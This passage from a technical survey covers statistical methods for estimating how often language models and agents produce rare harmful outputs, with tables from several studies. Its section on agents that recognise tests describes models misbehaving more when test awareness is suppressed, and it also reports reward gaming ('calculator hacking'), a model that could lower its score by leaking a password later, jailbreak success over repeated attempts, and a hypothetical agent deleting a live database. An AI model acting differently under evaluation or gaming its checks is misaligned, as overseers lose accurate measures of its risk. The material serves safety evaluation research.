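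In the twenty-token example, suppose there is a single checkpoint after ten tokens and one bin for each number of bad tokens. All prefixes in a bin have the same value, so V is zero. The relative variance per sample falls by a factor of roughly 46, from 1.7 × 10⁷ to about 380,000, and each walker still generates only 20 tokens. With random bins of equal size, π equals α, so there is no gain, and V is no longer zero. Every checkpoint then adds the full variance of the prefix value, which approaches p(1 − p) near the end of the response.

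The formula requires fixed bins, but Liu and colleagues form some of their bins by clustering the current walkers, so they treat it as an approximation and a diagnostic. They also prove that, for finite N, the variance is at most K/(2aN) if every occupied bin receives at least a fraction a of the walkers. This bound doesn't shrink with p. With 20 stretches, ten equally filled bins and 14,336 walkers, it allows a standard deviation of about 0.08, which is too large to be useful for estimating a probability of 10⁻⁵.

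### Choosing the bins

The harm score of the text so far, the obvious basis for the bins, separates prefixes poorly early in a response. The text usually contains nothing harmful yet, so the judge gives nearly the same score to prefixes with very different chances of becoming harmful, and they share a bin.

Liu and colleagues therefore start with the model's own activations, which other researchers have found to carry some information about whether the response will be safe. They cluster prefixes with similar activations, then switch to the harm score at a set checkpoint. Clustering requires no training or examples of harm, but it doesn't identify which cluster is dangerous. Dividing walkers equally among the clusters gives unusual prefixes more walkers than their probability warrants, so the method relies on harmful responses starting unusually.

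### The story test

The main test used the same 33-million-parameter story-writing model as the comparison with steering. The prompt describes a girl trying to open an old cabinet, and the rare event is a continuation that a classifier marks as toxic. Each run used 14,336 samples. The gain compares the spread of the estimates across runs with the spread given by the formula for plain sampling.

| Basis of the bins | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Estimates of zero | Final responses in the event | Gain |
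|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, averaged over tokens, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 77% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8% | 54% | 1.01 |
| Score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 97% | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |

With the best bins, each sample was worth about two from plain sampling. Bins based on the score alone did worse than plain sampling, even though nearly all their final responses were toxic. Many of those responses presumably descended from the same few prefixes and so carried little separate information. The effective sample size doesn't reveal this either. It was largest, at 4,085, for the random bins, which returned zero in nine runs out of ten.

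The standard deviation exceeds the mean in every row. A normal curve with the mean and standard deviation of the best row would put a quarter of its probability below zero, but estimates can't be negative, so the normal approximation is not yet usable at this sample size. From a single run, we can conclude little more than that the probability is probably somewhere around 10⁻⁵. This is still an improvement over plain sampling, which would return zero in 84% of such runs.

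Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close their average estimates came to the reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, but the data are too noisy to support that ranking. The reference comes from about a million plain samples with only 13 hits, so its relative error is 28%. The average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25% even with the best bins. An average within 1% of the reference and one that is 35% off could both be due to chance.

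The gain is more informative but also uncertain. Even if the estimates were normally distributed, 40 runs would be consistent with a true gain anywhere between about 1.3 and 3.2, and skewed estimates make the range wider. The layers and switching points in the table were also selected from a larger set tried on these stories, and someone estimating the probability of a new event would have to choose them in advance. Liu and colleagues suggest the final layer, averaged over all the tokens written so far, as a comparatively reliable choice.

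### Larger models and changed definitions

The tests on Llama-3.1-8B, with the same budget as in the comparison with steering, concerned much more common events:

| Request about | Reference probability | Average estimate | Standard deviation, Weighted Ensemble | Standard deviation, plain sampling (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6 × 10⁻² | 2.2 × 10⁻² | 5.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻³ |
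| Hate speech | 3.8 × 10⁻² | 3.2 × 10⁻² | 7.6 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Illegal goods | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |

Weighted Ensemble came closer to the reference than steering did on all three requests. But on the first two it was no more precise than plain sampling, which a developer would already use at these probabilities. The results suggest a gain, of about fivefold, only for the rarest event, and five runs are too few to distinguish that from no gain. The experiments did not test the method on a large model at probabilities of 10⁻⁵ or below, where a developer would need it.

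Weighted Ensemble's clearest advantage appears when the judge's instructions change after sampling, a change that left steering's recycled estimate 58% too low. Weighted Ensemble keeps ordinary responses in its population with their correct weights, so the same samples give an unbiased estimate for any new event. Liu and colleagues tested this on a prompt set in a forest, rather than the cabinet story, by lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3. This raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. With bins based on activations, the recycled estimates were within about 2% of the new reference probability. Unbiased estimates won't always be this precise, because the bins and the allocation were chosen for the old event.

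Clustering by activations requires access to the model's internals. A tester without that access could use the harm score alone, if the provider's interface lets users continue a response from any prefix, but this version did worse than plain sampling on the story. Liu and colleagues propose clustering with a separate text encoder instead, and leave testing this to future work.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

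A learned substitute for the prefix value can do more than choose which prefixes to copy. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trained a function of this kind, which they call a twist, and used it at every token. Sequential Monte Carlo is the general name for methods that extend a population of particles, weight them and resample. Write g(s) for the twist, set it to 1 for the empty prefix, and replace it by the event's indicator once the response is complete. The method then works as follows:

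1. Extend each particle s by a token v drawn from a proposal q(v | s). A natural choice is proportional to P(v | s)g(s + v).
2. Give the particle the weight P(v | s)g(s + v)/[q(v | s)g(s)].
3. Record the average weight, then resample the particles in proportion to their weights.
4. At the end of the response, multiply the recorded averages.

If g were exactly the prefix value, every particle would have weight p at the first token and weight 1 from then on, so the product would be exactly p. With any other twist, the estimate is still unbiased as long as neither g nor q is zero on a path that leads to the event. The early values of g cancel out of the product, much as the choice of bins doesn't affect the argument for Weighted Ensemble. A poor twist increases the variance because it can give a low weight to the prefixes that matter, and resampling then removes them from nearly every run.

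Zhao and colleagues train the twist contrastively, raising g on prefixes of responses that follow the target distribution and lowering it on prefixes that the current twist overweights. For a rare event, the target distribution is the model's distribution restricted to the event, so the training requires the responses that are hard to find. At p = 10⁻⁵, a batch of 1,000 ordinary responses has a 1% chance of containing one.

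Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, address this difficulty when generating text that must satisfy an unlikely constraint. They use self-distillation, retraining the base model on the sampler's output so that suitable responses become less rare, and then learn the twist again. Someone estimating a probability can use a retrained model to propose text, but still has to compute the weights with the original model, or the estimate will describe the retrained one.

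Another way around the shortage is to train the twists in stages, on progressively rarer events. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, an earlier 2026 paper that Liu and colleagues cite, takes this approach and shares four authors with Weighted Ensemble. If each event is ten times rarer than the last, a sampler that works well at one level should still produce plenty of examples of the next. The method uses the same staged approach as the cross-entropy method, but with a twist instead of a table of token probabilities, and it also needs a judge that grades responses.

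For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran the 2024 method, without the levels. On the cabinet story, 45% of its final responses were toxic, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. The formula used for Weighted Ensemble gives a gain of 0.47, meaning the method was about half as efficient as plain sampling, before counting training.

On Llama-3.1-8B it did worse. Its average estimates were 54% too low for disinformation and 79% too low for hate speech. For illegal goods it found no harmful responses in five runs totaling 5,120 samples, whereas the same number of plain samples would contain about 13 on average. The event was common enough for ordinary samples to supply training examples, so these results look more like a badly fitted twist than a limit of the method. With a truly rare event, a developer would have no reference probability to compare against and so could not detect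 the bad fit this way.

### Markov chains over whole responses

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, work with finished responses instead of a population of prefixes. They borrow the method, transition path sampling, from chemistry and statistical physics, where it serves to study rare changes such as a molecule switching shape. Their proposals are exponential tilts,

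P_λ(y) = P(y) exp(−λφ(y))/Z(λ),

where φ is a score of the whole response and a negative λ makes high scores more common. No language model can write text from P_λ directly, so they run a Markov chain:

1. Cut the current response at a random point.
2. Let a model write a new ending from there.
3. Accept or reject the new response with a Metropolis–Hastings test. If it fails, keep the old one.

Regenerating everything after the cut avoids the recalculation that changing a single early token requires. The acceptance test also simplifies when the response has a fixed length, the cut is uniformly random and the target model generates the ending, because the model's probabilities cancel. The chain then accepts the new response y′ with probability min(1, exp(−λ[φ(y′) − φ(y)])).

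To recover a probability, one has to undo the bias, and that requires the unknown constants Z(λ). Dorman and colleagues run chains at several strengths λ₁, …, λ_K and pool the samples with the Multistate Bennett Acceptance Ratio (MBAR), a standard tool for free-energy calculations. It treats the pool as a sample from a mixture in which strength λ_k has share α_k, normally its share of the samples. A response then has the importance weight

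w(y) = 1/Σ α_k exp(−λ_kφ(y))/Z(λ_k), summed over the strengths.

The target model's probability P(y) cancels, so the weight depends only on the score. Each Z(λ) is an average of exp(−λφ) under the target model, which the same weighted samples can estimate. This gives K simultaneous equations, which determine the K unknown constants up to a common factor, and Z(0) = 1 fixes that factor. The estimate of p is the weighted share of pooled samples that fall in the event.

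This works well only if neighbouring bias strengths produce overlapping scores. In the twenty-token example, the unbiased distribution averages 2 bad tokens and the ideal tilt averages 12, with standard deviations of about 1.3 and 2.2. Few responses are plausible under both, so a chain with an intermediate bias, averaging about 6 bad tokens, would help connect them.

The experiments use TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories, and score its responses in two ways. The first score is the automated readability index, which rates how hard a text is to read from the lengths of its words and sentences. It is used to estimate how often a model trained on easy stories writes something very difficult. The second score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its response, and it is used to find extremely likely or unlikely responses.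 Both scores vary gradually over all responses, unlike a yes-or-no verdict on harm. Dorman and colleagues chose a small model because it can generate millions of ordinary samples for comparison, and they present the work as a practical starting point, not as a safety evaluation.

They also calculate uncertainty differently for the two kinds of estimate. For plain samples they use Wilson intervals, a standard interval for proportions that keeps a positive width even when there are no hits. For the pooled estimates they use the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data and measures how much the answer varies. Successive states of a chain resemble each other, so a bootstrap that treats them as independent gives intervals that are too narrow. Resampling also cannot add a kind of response that the chains never visited, so if no chain reached the event, the estimate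 remains zero.

Such a chain can move too slowly. In the twenty-token example, a chain that follows the ideal tilt accepts a new last token about 50% of the time, a new second half about 1.1% of the time and a completely new response about 0.03% of the time, because a fresh ending from the target model rarely contains enough bad tokens to match the old one. With uniformly random cuts, it redraws the first token only about once in 70,000 moves. The chain would therefore vary the end of the response while hardly changing the opening, even though the opening words often determine whether a model refuses. Chains with a weaker bias move more freely, and a technique called replica exchange lets chains with different bias strengths swap states, which can carry new openings to the strongly biased ones.

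## Agents that act over many steps

An agent writes a command or a tool call, receives a response such as a file, an error message or a user's reply, and writes again with that response in its context. One run can contain dozens of these exchanges and many thousands of tokens. Its outcome depends on chance in both the environment and the model, and the harm may be a single irreversible action during otherwise ordinary work.

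### What cancels and what has to be saved

Write a run as a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on, where aₜ is everything the model writes at step t and oₜ is the environment's answer. With hₜ for the history before step t, the run's probability is

P(run) = Π P(aₜ | hₜ) × E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ),

where E is the environment's distribution. If we replace the model with a proposal q and leave the environment alone, the E factors cancel from the importance weight:

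w(run) = Π P(aₜ | hₜ)/q(aₜ | hₜ).

A tester therefore doesn't need to know how likely a server is to time out, as long as the test environment times out as often as the real one. The same is true of a second language model that plays the user. The environment's probabilities don't cancel if it treats the proposal differently from the target model, for example if the proposal runs more slowly and causes extra time-outs. The weight is still a product over every token the model writes, so it varies enormously across long runs, as it does across long responses.

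Altering only the model also limits how common the proposal can make the event. Suppose a harmful outcome requires a backup server to be down, which happens in one run in 10,000 whatever the model does. No altered model can produce the event in more than one run in 10,000. The relative variance is therefore at least about 10,000 per sample, so a relative error of 10% takes about a million runs even with the best altered model. To need fewer runs, the tester would have to make outages more common too, and would then need their real probability to compute the weight.

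Splitting copies a run partway through, so it has to save and restore the run's complete state. For a single response, that state is just the text so far, but for an agent it also includes files, databases, running processes, permissions and messages already sent. A snapshot of a virtual machine can restore one computer, but it can't recall an email or undo changes on another company's server. Each copy also needs its own database, because a deletion in a shared one would affect the other runs.

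Testers usually replace such services with imitations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulation. The simulation uses imitations of any tools that change something, so the tests don't cover lasting changes or side effects. A batch of 100 runs takes just under ten minutes. Supporting a bound of 10⁻⁶ on the probability of failure would require 3 million runs without a failure, which would take about 208 days if the batches ran one after another at ten minutes each.

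*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies sequential Monte Carlo to language-model agents in digital environments that are easy to run in parallel. It uses the method to improve the agents' behaviour and doesn't estimate how often they fail.

### A deleted database

Take an agent whose job is to repair a failed software update, and let the event be that it deletes a table from the company's live database. Plausible levels, with invented probabilities, are:

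| Level | Chance of reaching it from the previous level | What the checkpoint must add |
|---|---|---|
| The agent connects to the live server | 1 in 10 | The open connection |
| It obtains administrator rights | 1 in 50 | The new permissions |
| It writes a command that would delete a table | 1 in 100 | The command, before it runs |
| It confirms the command, and the table is gone | 1 in 20 | Nothing, because the event has occurred |

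The product of the level probabilities is 10⁻⁶. With N independent runs at each level, the relative variance of the estimate is (9 + 49 + 99 + 19)/N, or 176/N, so about 17,600 runs per level give a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling needs 10⁸ runs for the same relative error.

Suppose the agent can also delete the table without passing any of the first three levels. Early in the run, it starts a script that resets the test database, but a configuration file points the script at the live one. If this happens in three runs per million, the true probability of deletion rises from 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶. An estimator that counts only runs that pass the levels in order still converges to 10⁻⁶.

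The estimator becomes unbiased again if any run that deletes the table counts as having passed every level, but the levels don't make the script accident more common. With 17,600 starting runs, there is a 95% chance that none includes the accident, in which case the estimate is still about 10⁻⁶. If one run does include it, the estimate jumps to about 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is 14 times too high. To get a more accurate estimate, the tester has to think of the script in advance and give it its own levels.

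### The milestone method

The closest direct test of splitting on language-model agents measures how often they succeed at hard tasks. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed estimating this success rate using milestones, subtasks that the agent has to complete in order. The tester starts the agent several times from just after each milestone, measures how often it reaches the next one, and multiplies the success rates.

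Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) prove in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that estimating the pass rate of each milestone separately and multiplying the results reduces the variance for a given number of samples per milestone. If the agent passes each of two milestones 1% of the time, the relative variance is 198/N with N samples per milestone, compared with 9,999/N for N complete runs.

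They also tested the method on ten tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 samples per milestone. They graded the complete runs in two ways. The strict grading required a correct answer at every milestone, in order, whereas the other looked only at the final answer. These are six of the ten tasks:

| Task | Success rate, strict grading | Milestone estimate | Success rate, final answer only |
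|---|---|---|---|
| Following clues through folders | 46% | 39% | 79% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 58% | 56% | 91% |
| Analysing food sales | 73% | 77% | 95% |
| Solving a gift-exchange puzzle | 38% | 32% | 48% |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Modifying a program twice | 1% | 0.1% | 3% |

Under strict grading, the success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one task, the last in the table, and that rate is based on a single success. When only the final answer counted, the rate was above the interval for seven of the ten tasks. Two of those seven rates were above it by less than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs, but the largest gaps are far too big to be due to chance. All ten milestone estimates were below the final-answer rate, typically by a factor of about 1.3.

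As in the database example, the estimate is too low because many successful agents had missed a milestone. In the folder task, 33 of the 79 runs with a correct final answer had failed the strict grading. The strict results suggest that the multiplication itself works. But none of these tasks had a success rate below 1%, so the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy for rare events.

Phuong and colleagues' original version also starts the agent from a solution written by a person, whereas splitting restarts it from states it reached itself. Højmark and colleagues sampled from the agent's own successful runs instead, so their results don't measure the error from starting with a human-written solution.

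*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large the error can be when success rates measured from fresh states are multiplied. Suppose a hidden factor is present in 1% of runs, and the agent passes two milestones when the factor is present and neither when it is absent. Tests from fresh states give a 1% success rate for each milestone and a product of 10⁻⁴, but the true probability of passing both is 1%. An agent's early misreading of its instructions could be such a factor. True splitting would copy the misreading along with the rest of the run, so the measured success rate at the second milestone would be close to 1.

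Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues mainly ask what a tester can conclude when every milestone run fails. On one of Phuong's tasks, two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at all four milestones. If an agent had the same 8.8% success rate at each milestone, it would fail all forty runs with a probability of 2.5%. It would pass all four milestones in one uninterrupted run with a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

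But a deployed agent may try again, and the risk then depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. The forty failures are enough to keep the chance of completing the task below 1% for 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed. In the database example, permissions that last from one session to the next would put the agent closer to the case where it keeps its milestones.

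Both figures assume that the agent can't skip any milestone and that, after any given history, its chance of success is no higher in deployment than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the milestone runs don't test the second assumption.

Phuong and colleagues proposed another method for tasks the agent fails even with milestones. At each step the model writes several options, a human expert picks the first useful one, and the estimate is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is the option's rank. Højmark and colleagues point out that this amounts to importance sampling with the wrong weights. If every option would work, the expert picks the first, and the estimate still halves. On the doubling task, which has eight milestones and a 96% success rate, the method gave 0.4%, or about (½)⁸.

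### Precedents from driving and robotics

Researchers applied rare-event methods to other systems that act over many steps well before language-model agents. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the cross-entropy method on a simulated motorway with six vehicles, one of them under test. They scored each run by its shortest time to collision. About 500 random numbers set the starting positions, the speeds and the behaviour of the other drivers.

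The learned proposal boxed in the test car and made the vehicles behind it faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous cases as plain sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues kept the proposal close to the original distribution to control the importance weights.

The gain is smaller once the training simulations are counted. For one controller, the method used 500,000 simulations to learn the proposal and another 100,000 for the estimate. At the rarest threshold, with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, the relative error was 45%. Plain sampling with all 600,000 simulations would have had a relative error of about 37%. A second controller, which drove from camera images, was about 15 times slower to simulate, so O'Kelly and colleagues trained its proposal on only 20,000 simulations and kept the settings they had tuned on the first controller.

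*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hard levels of splitting with gradually stronger exponential tilts. Its Markov chains follow the gradient of the score, and a neural network reshapes successive distributions so that they overlap more. The paper compared the methods using equal numbers of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table gives the mean squared relative error over ten repetitions, so 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10%.

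| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Adaptive splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in wind | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Racing agent A | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Racing agent B | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Splitting worked very well on the rocket but did worse than plain sampling on the hill, where the failures occupy a thin, irregular region that the chains explored poorly. The reference probabilities for the rocket and the hill come from 50 million plain simulations each. The racing agents had only 2 million, so their figures measure the variance of the estimates but not their bias.

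In all these tests, a list of random numbers drawn at the start determined the conditions of the run. The methods could change the list slightly and simulate again from the beginning, without saving any intermediate state. The score also showed whether a safe run had come close to failure. One could treat the random numbers behind a language model's token choices in the same way, but changing one token can make the rest of the run very different.

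Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied failures that can only be marked yes or no. Their trained humanoid robot, which had to stay standing in simulation, fell about once in 110,000 runs. These falls were too rare to train a failure predictor on, so they trained one on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fell more often. The predictor estimates how likely the agent is to fall given its starting position, and an importance-sampling proposal then samples the dangerous positions more often.

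The proposal multiplies each position's probability by the *square root* of its predicted failure probability. This is the best choice when the tester controls the start of a run and chance decides the rest. If f(x) is the true failure probability from start x, the relative variance per sample is then

(E[√f(x)])²/p² − 1, with x drawn from the original distribution.

This is zero if one start in a million always leads to failure and the others never do. If every start fails with probability one in a million, it is about a million, the same as for plain sampling, because all starts are equally likely to fail.

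To estimate the failure probability within a factor of 3 of the reference in 95% of repetitions, the method needed 15,000 runs on the humanoid, compared with 510,000 for plain sampling. On a driving simulator it needed 750 instead of 11,000. Finding a single failure on the humanoid took about 3,100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. The reduction for estimation was only 34-fold because an estimate has to cover all the important kinds of failure. Including the time to train the predictor, the search for a failure was 61 times faster.

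Developers of language models also have earlier versions, so this approach may suit them better than methods that need a graded score. Uesato and colleagues warn that the approach fails if the final agent goes wrong in ways that the weaker ones did not. This might happen with an agent newly able to gain administrator rights.

### Estimates for language-model agents

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used importance sampling, splitting or subset simulation to estimate the probability of a rare failure in a tool-using language-model agent, with a reliable reference probability for comparison. Yang and colleagues cite agents that delete data as motivation, but they tested their method on short texts from GPT-2 and Gemma-2. Højmark and colleagues recommended Weighted Ensemble for agents in 2024, and Liu and colleagues have since tried it, but only on single responses.

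The best comparison between predicted and actual failure rates uses plain sampling. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers used the same grader to measure the rates in real use. Predictions were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates.

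The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to regenerate responses in its own conversations. Most of the large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved unrealistically. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

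A better sampling method can't correct such an error. The environment's probabilities cancel from the importance weight only because the same test environment appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the estimate describes failures in that environment. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's approach also loses resolution for very rare events.

### Agents that recognise a test

The agent may detect differences between the test and real use and change its behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises two investigations from 2025, one by OpenAI with Apollo Research and one by Anthropic. In both, models often recognised that they were being tested, and they misbehaved more when the researchers suppressed that recognition.

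Suppose the agent takes a fraction a of test runs for a test and fails in them with probability p_T. In the other runs it fails with probability p_R, as it would in real use. The test then measures

a × p_T + (1 − a) × p_R.

With a = 99%, p_T = 10⁻⁷ and p_R = 10⁻⁴, the estimate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, about 90 times below the real rate. More samples would reduce the random error in the estimate without correcting this bias.

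If an agent is more cautious when it recognises a test, importance sampling doesn't correct for this, even if the proposal model never recognises the test. The weights make the estimate reflect the target model's behaviour under test, including its caution. Without the weights, the estimate is the proposal model's failure rate. Splitting from prepared states could make the agent more likely to recognise the test if it is given a history that it would not have written itself.

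Models are less likely to recognize a test when it is realistic. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in their replayed conversations as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. But the UK AI Security Institute warns in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that models may inevitably recognize some tests. Many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, so a model has good reason to suspect a test, and developers have no real conversations to replay.

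## Extrapolating to rates that were never observed

Importance sampling and splitting have to produce the event before they can estimate its probability. Extrapolation instead involves measuring something easier to observe, fitting a trend to it, and extending that trend to where the event is rare. This usually takes far fewer samples, but the estimate is wrong if the trend doesn't hold that far.

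### The worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how a model will behave on far more queries than anyone has tested. They start from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's response to it shows a given behaviour. Two queries that have never produced a harmful answer may have very different values of p, and this difference is the information the method uses. For a deployment of n queries, the forecast is the value of p that one query in n exceeds:

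1. Measure p for each of m test queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share S of all queries that score at least as high as each of them.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Set S = 1/n, which gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard distributions, and the line corresponds to the Gumbel distribution.

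On such a line, ln p shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has p above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has p above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 will have p above 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%) and one in 100,000 will have p above 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%).

The main tests concerned requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from 100 to 1,000 test queries. For most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular sentence, which a single run of the model gives exactly. They compared the tail fit with a simpler forecast that fits a normal curve to all the scores:

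| Quantity forecast | Typical error, tail fit | Typical error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment queries | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

These factors are averages on a logarithmic scale, and a minority of very bad forecasts account for most of the error in the first row. The tail fit came within a factor of ten of the highest p 72% of the time. If that figure and the first row's average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The tail fit was too low 34% of the time, and the normal curve was too low 72% of the time.

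Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test closer to real use, sampling at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking each for a keyword. The typical error was only a factor of 1.5, but the highest probabilities were already large. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have a p above 0.5.

### Where the line fails

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) separate the forecast's error into three main parts. The first is random noise in the highest test scores. With ten scores and the usual way of estimating S, this noise makes forecasts too high on average, which fits the pattern Jones and colleagues found. The second is curvature, because the true tail may bend up or down beyond the test data. The third arises when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. The line then describes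 only the other queries, so the forecast is too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability, among real user prompts marked as toxic, that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

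No forecaster can infer how a model will respond to a kind of query that is missing from its data, so one proposal is to change the model instead. The model is fine-tuned so that a line fitted to scores from a small test set predicts the highest scores in a larger one. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords and made leaks much rarer. But the training needs large sets of scored queries, and a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply.

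### Forecasts built on importance sampling

Using the probability of one fixed sentence leaves out every other harmful answer. Angell and colleagues replace it with their importance-sampling estimate of the probability of any harmful response. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They used 30% of Grok-3's rewordings of harmful requests to estimate F, and accurately predicted the worst case among the rest. This is a much easier forecast than those of Jones and colleagues. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the estimation set, and since each original request had 25 rewordings, a random split almost certainly put rewordings of nearly every request in both sets.

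The method also uses the observed shares without fitting a tail, so for any τ above the highest estimate in the test set, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, however large n is. One could fit a line to the estimates, as Jones and colleagues do, but if the steered model missed any harmful responses, that forecast would also be too low.

### Adding up a deployment

If each of n independent queries fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10⁻⁶ and a million queries, the expected number of failures is 1 and the chance of at least one is 63%.

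Phi-4's estimates of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one request and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for a light rewording show how sensitive this sum is to the mix of queries. Take both at face value and suppose that 100 million people send the request, some of them in the second wording:

| Share using the rewording | Average p | Expected harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
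| 1 in 10 million | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.016 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | over 99.99% |

In the third row, a thousand people out of 100 million raise the chance of a harmful answer from 0.05% to 78%. A test set of 10,000 queries from the same traffic would have a 90% chance of containing none of their queries.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and leave distribution shift to later work. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be as close as one likes by standard measures, including the KL divergence, and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail. When they fitted the line to the mildest family of prompts in the password game and used it to forecast the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

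The calculation also assumes that each query is a new request drawn at random, but an attacker who repeats the same request faces the same p each time. If 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, 99% of requests will still have failed after a thousand attempts. Using the average p of 1% for every request would instead give each one a success probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or nearly 100%.

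Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore estimate how success probabilities vary between requests. They fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, to the number of successes each request has in n attempts. If α is the fitted parameter that controls how many requests have probabilities near zero, the share of requests that still fail after N attempts shrinks roughly like N^(−α), so

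share broken after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n) × (n/N)^α.

With 159 harmful requests and 100 attempts at each, this method predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Plugging each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ gave an error of 12 points, largely because the formula treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. But in every setting, at least 72% of the requests were broken within 1,000 attempts, so the test provides little evidence about very rare failures. α also has to be estimated again for a different set of requests.

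### Blending the model with an unsafe one

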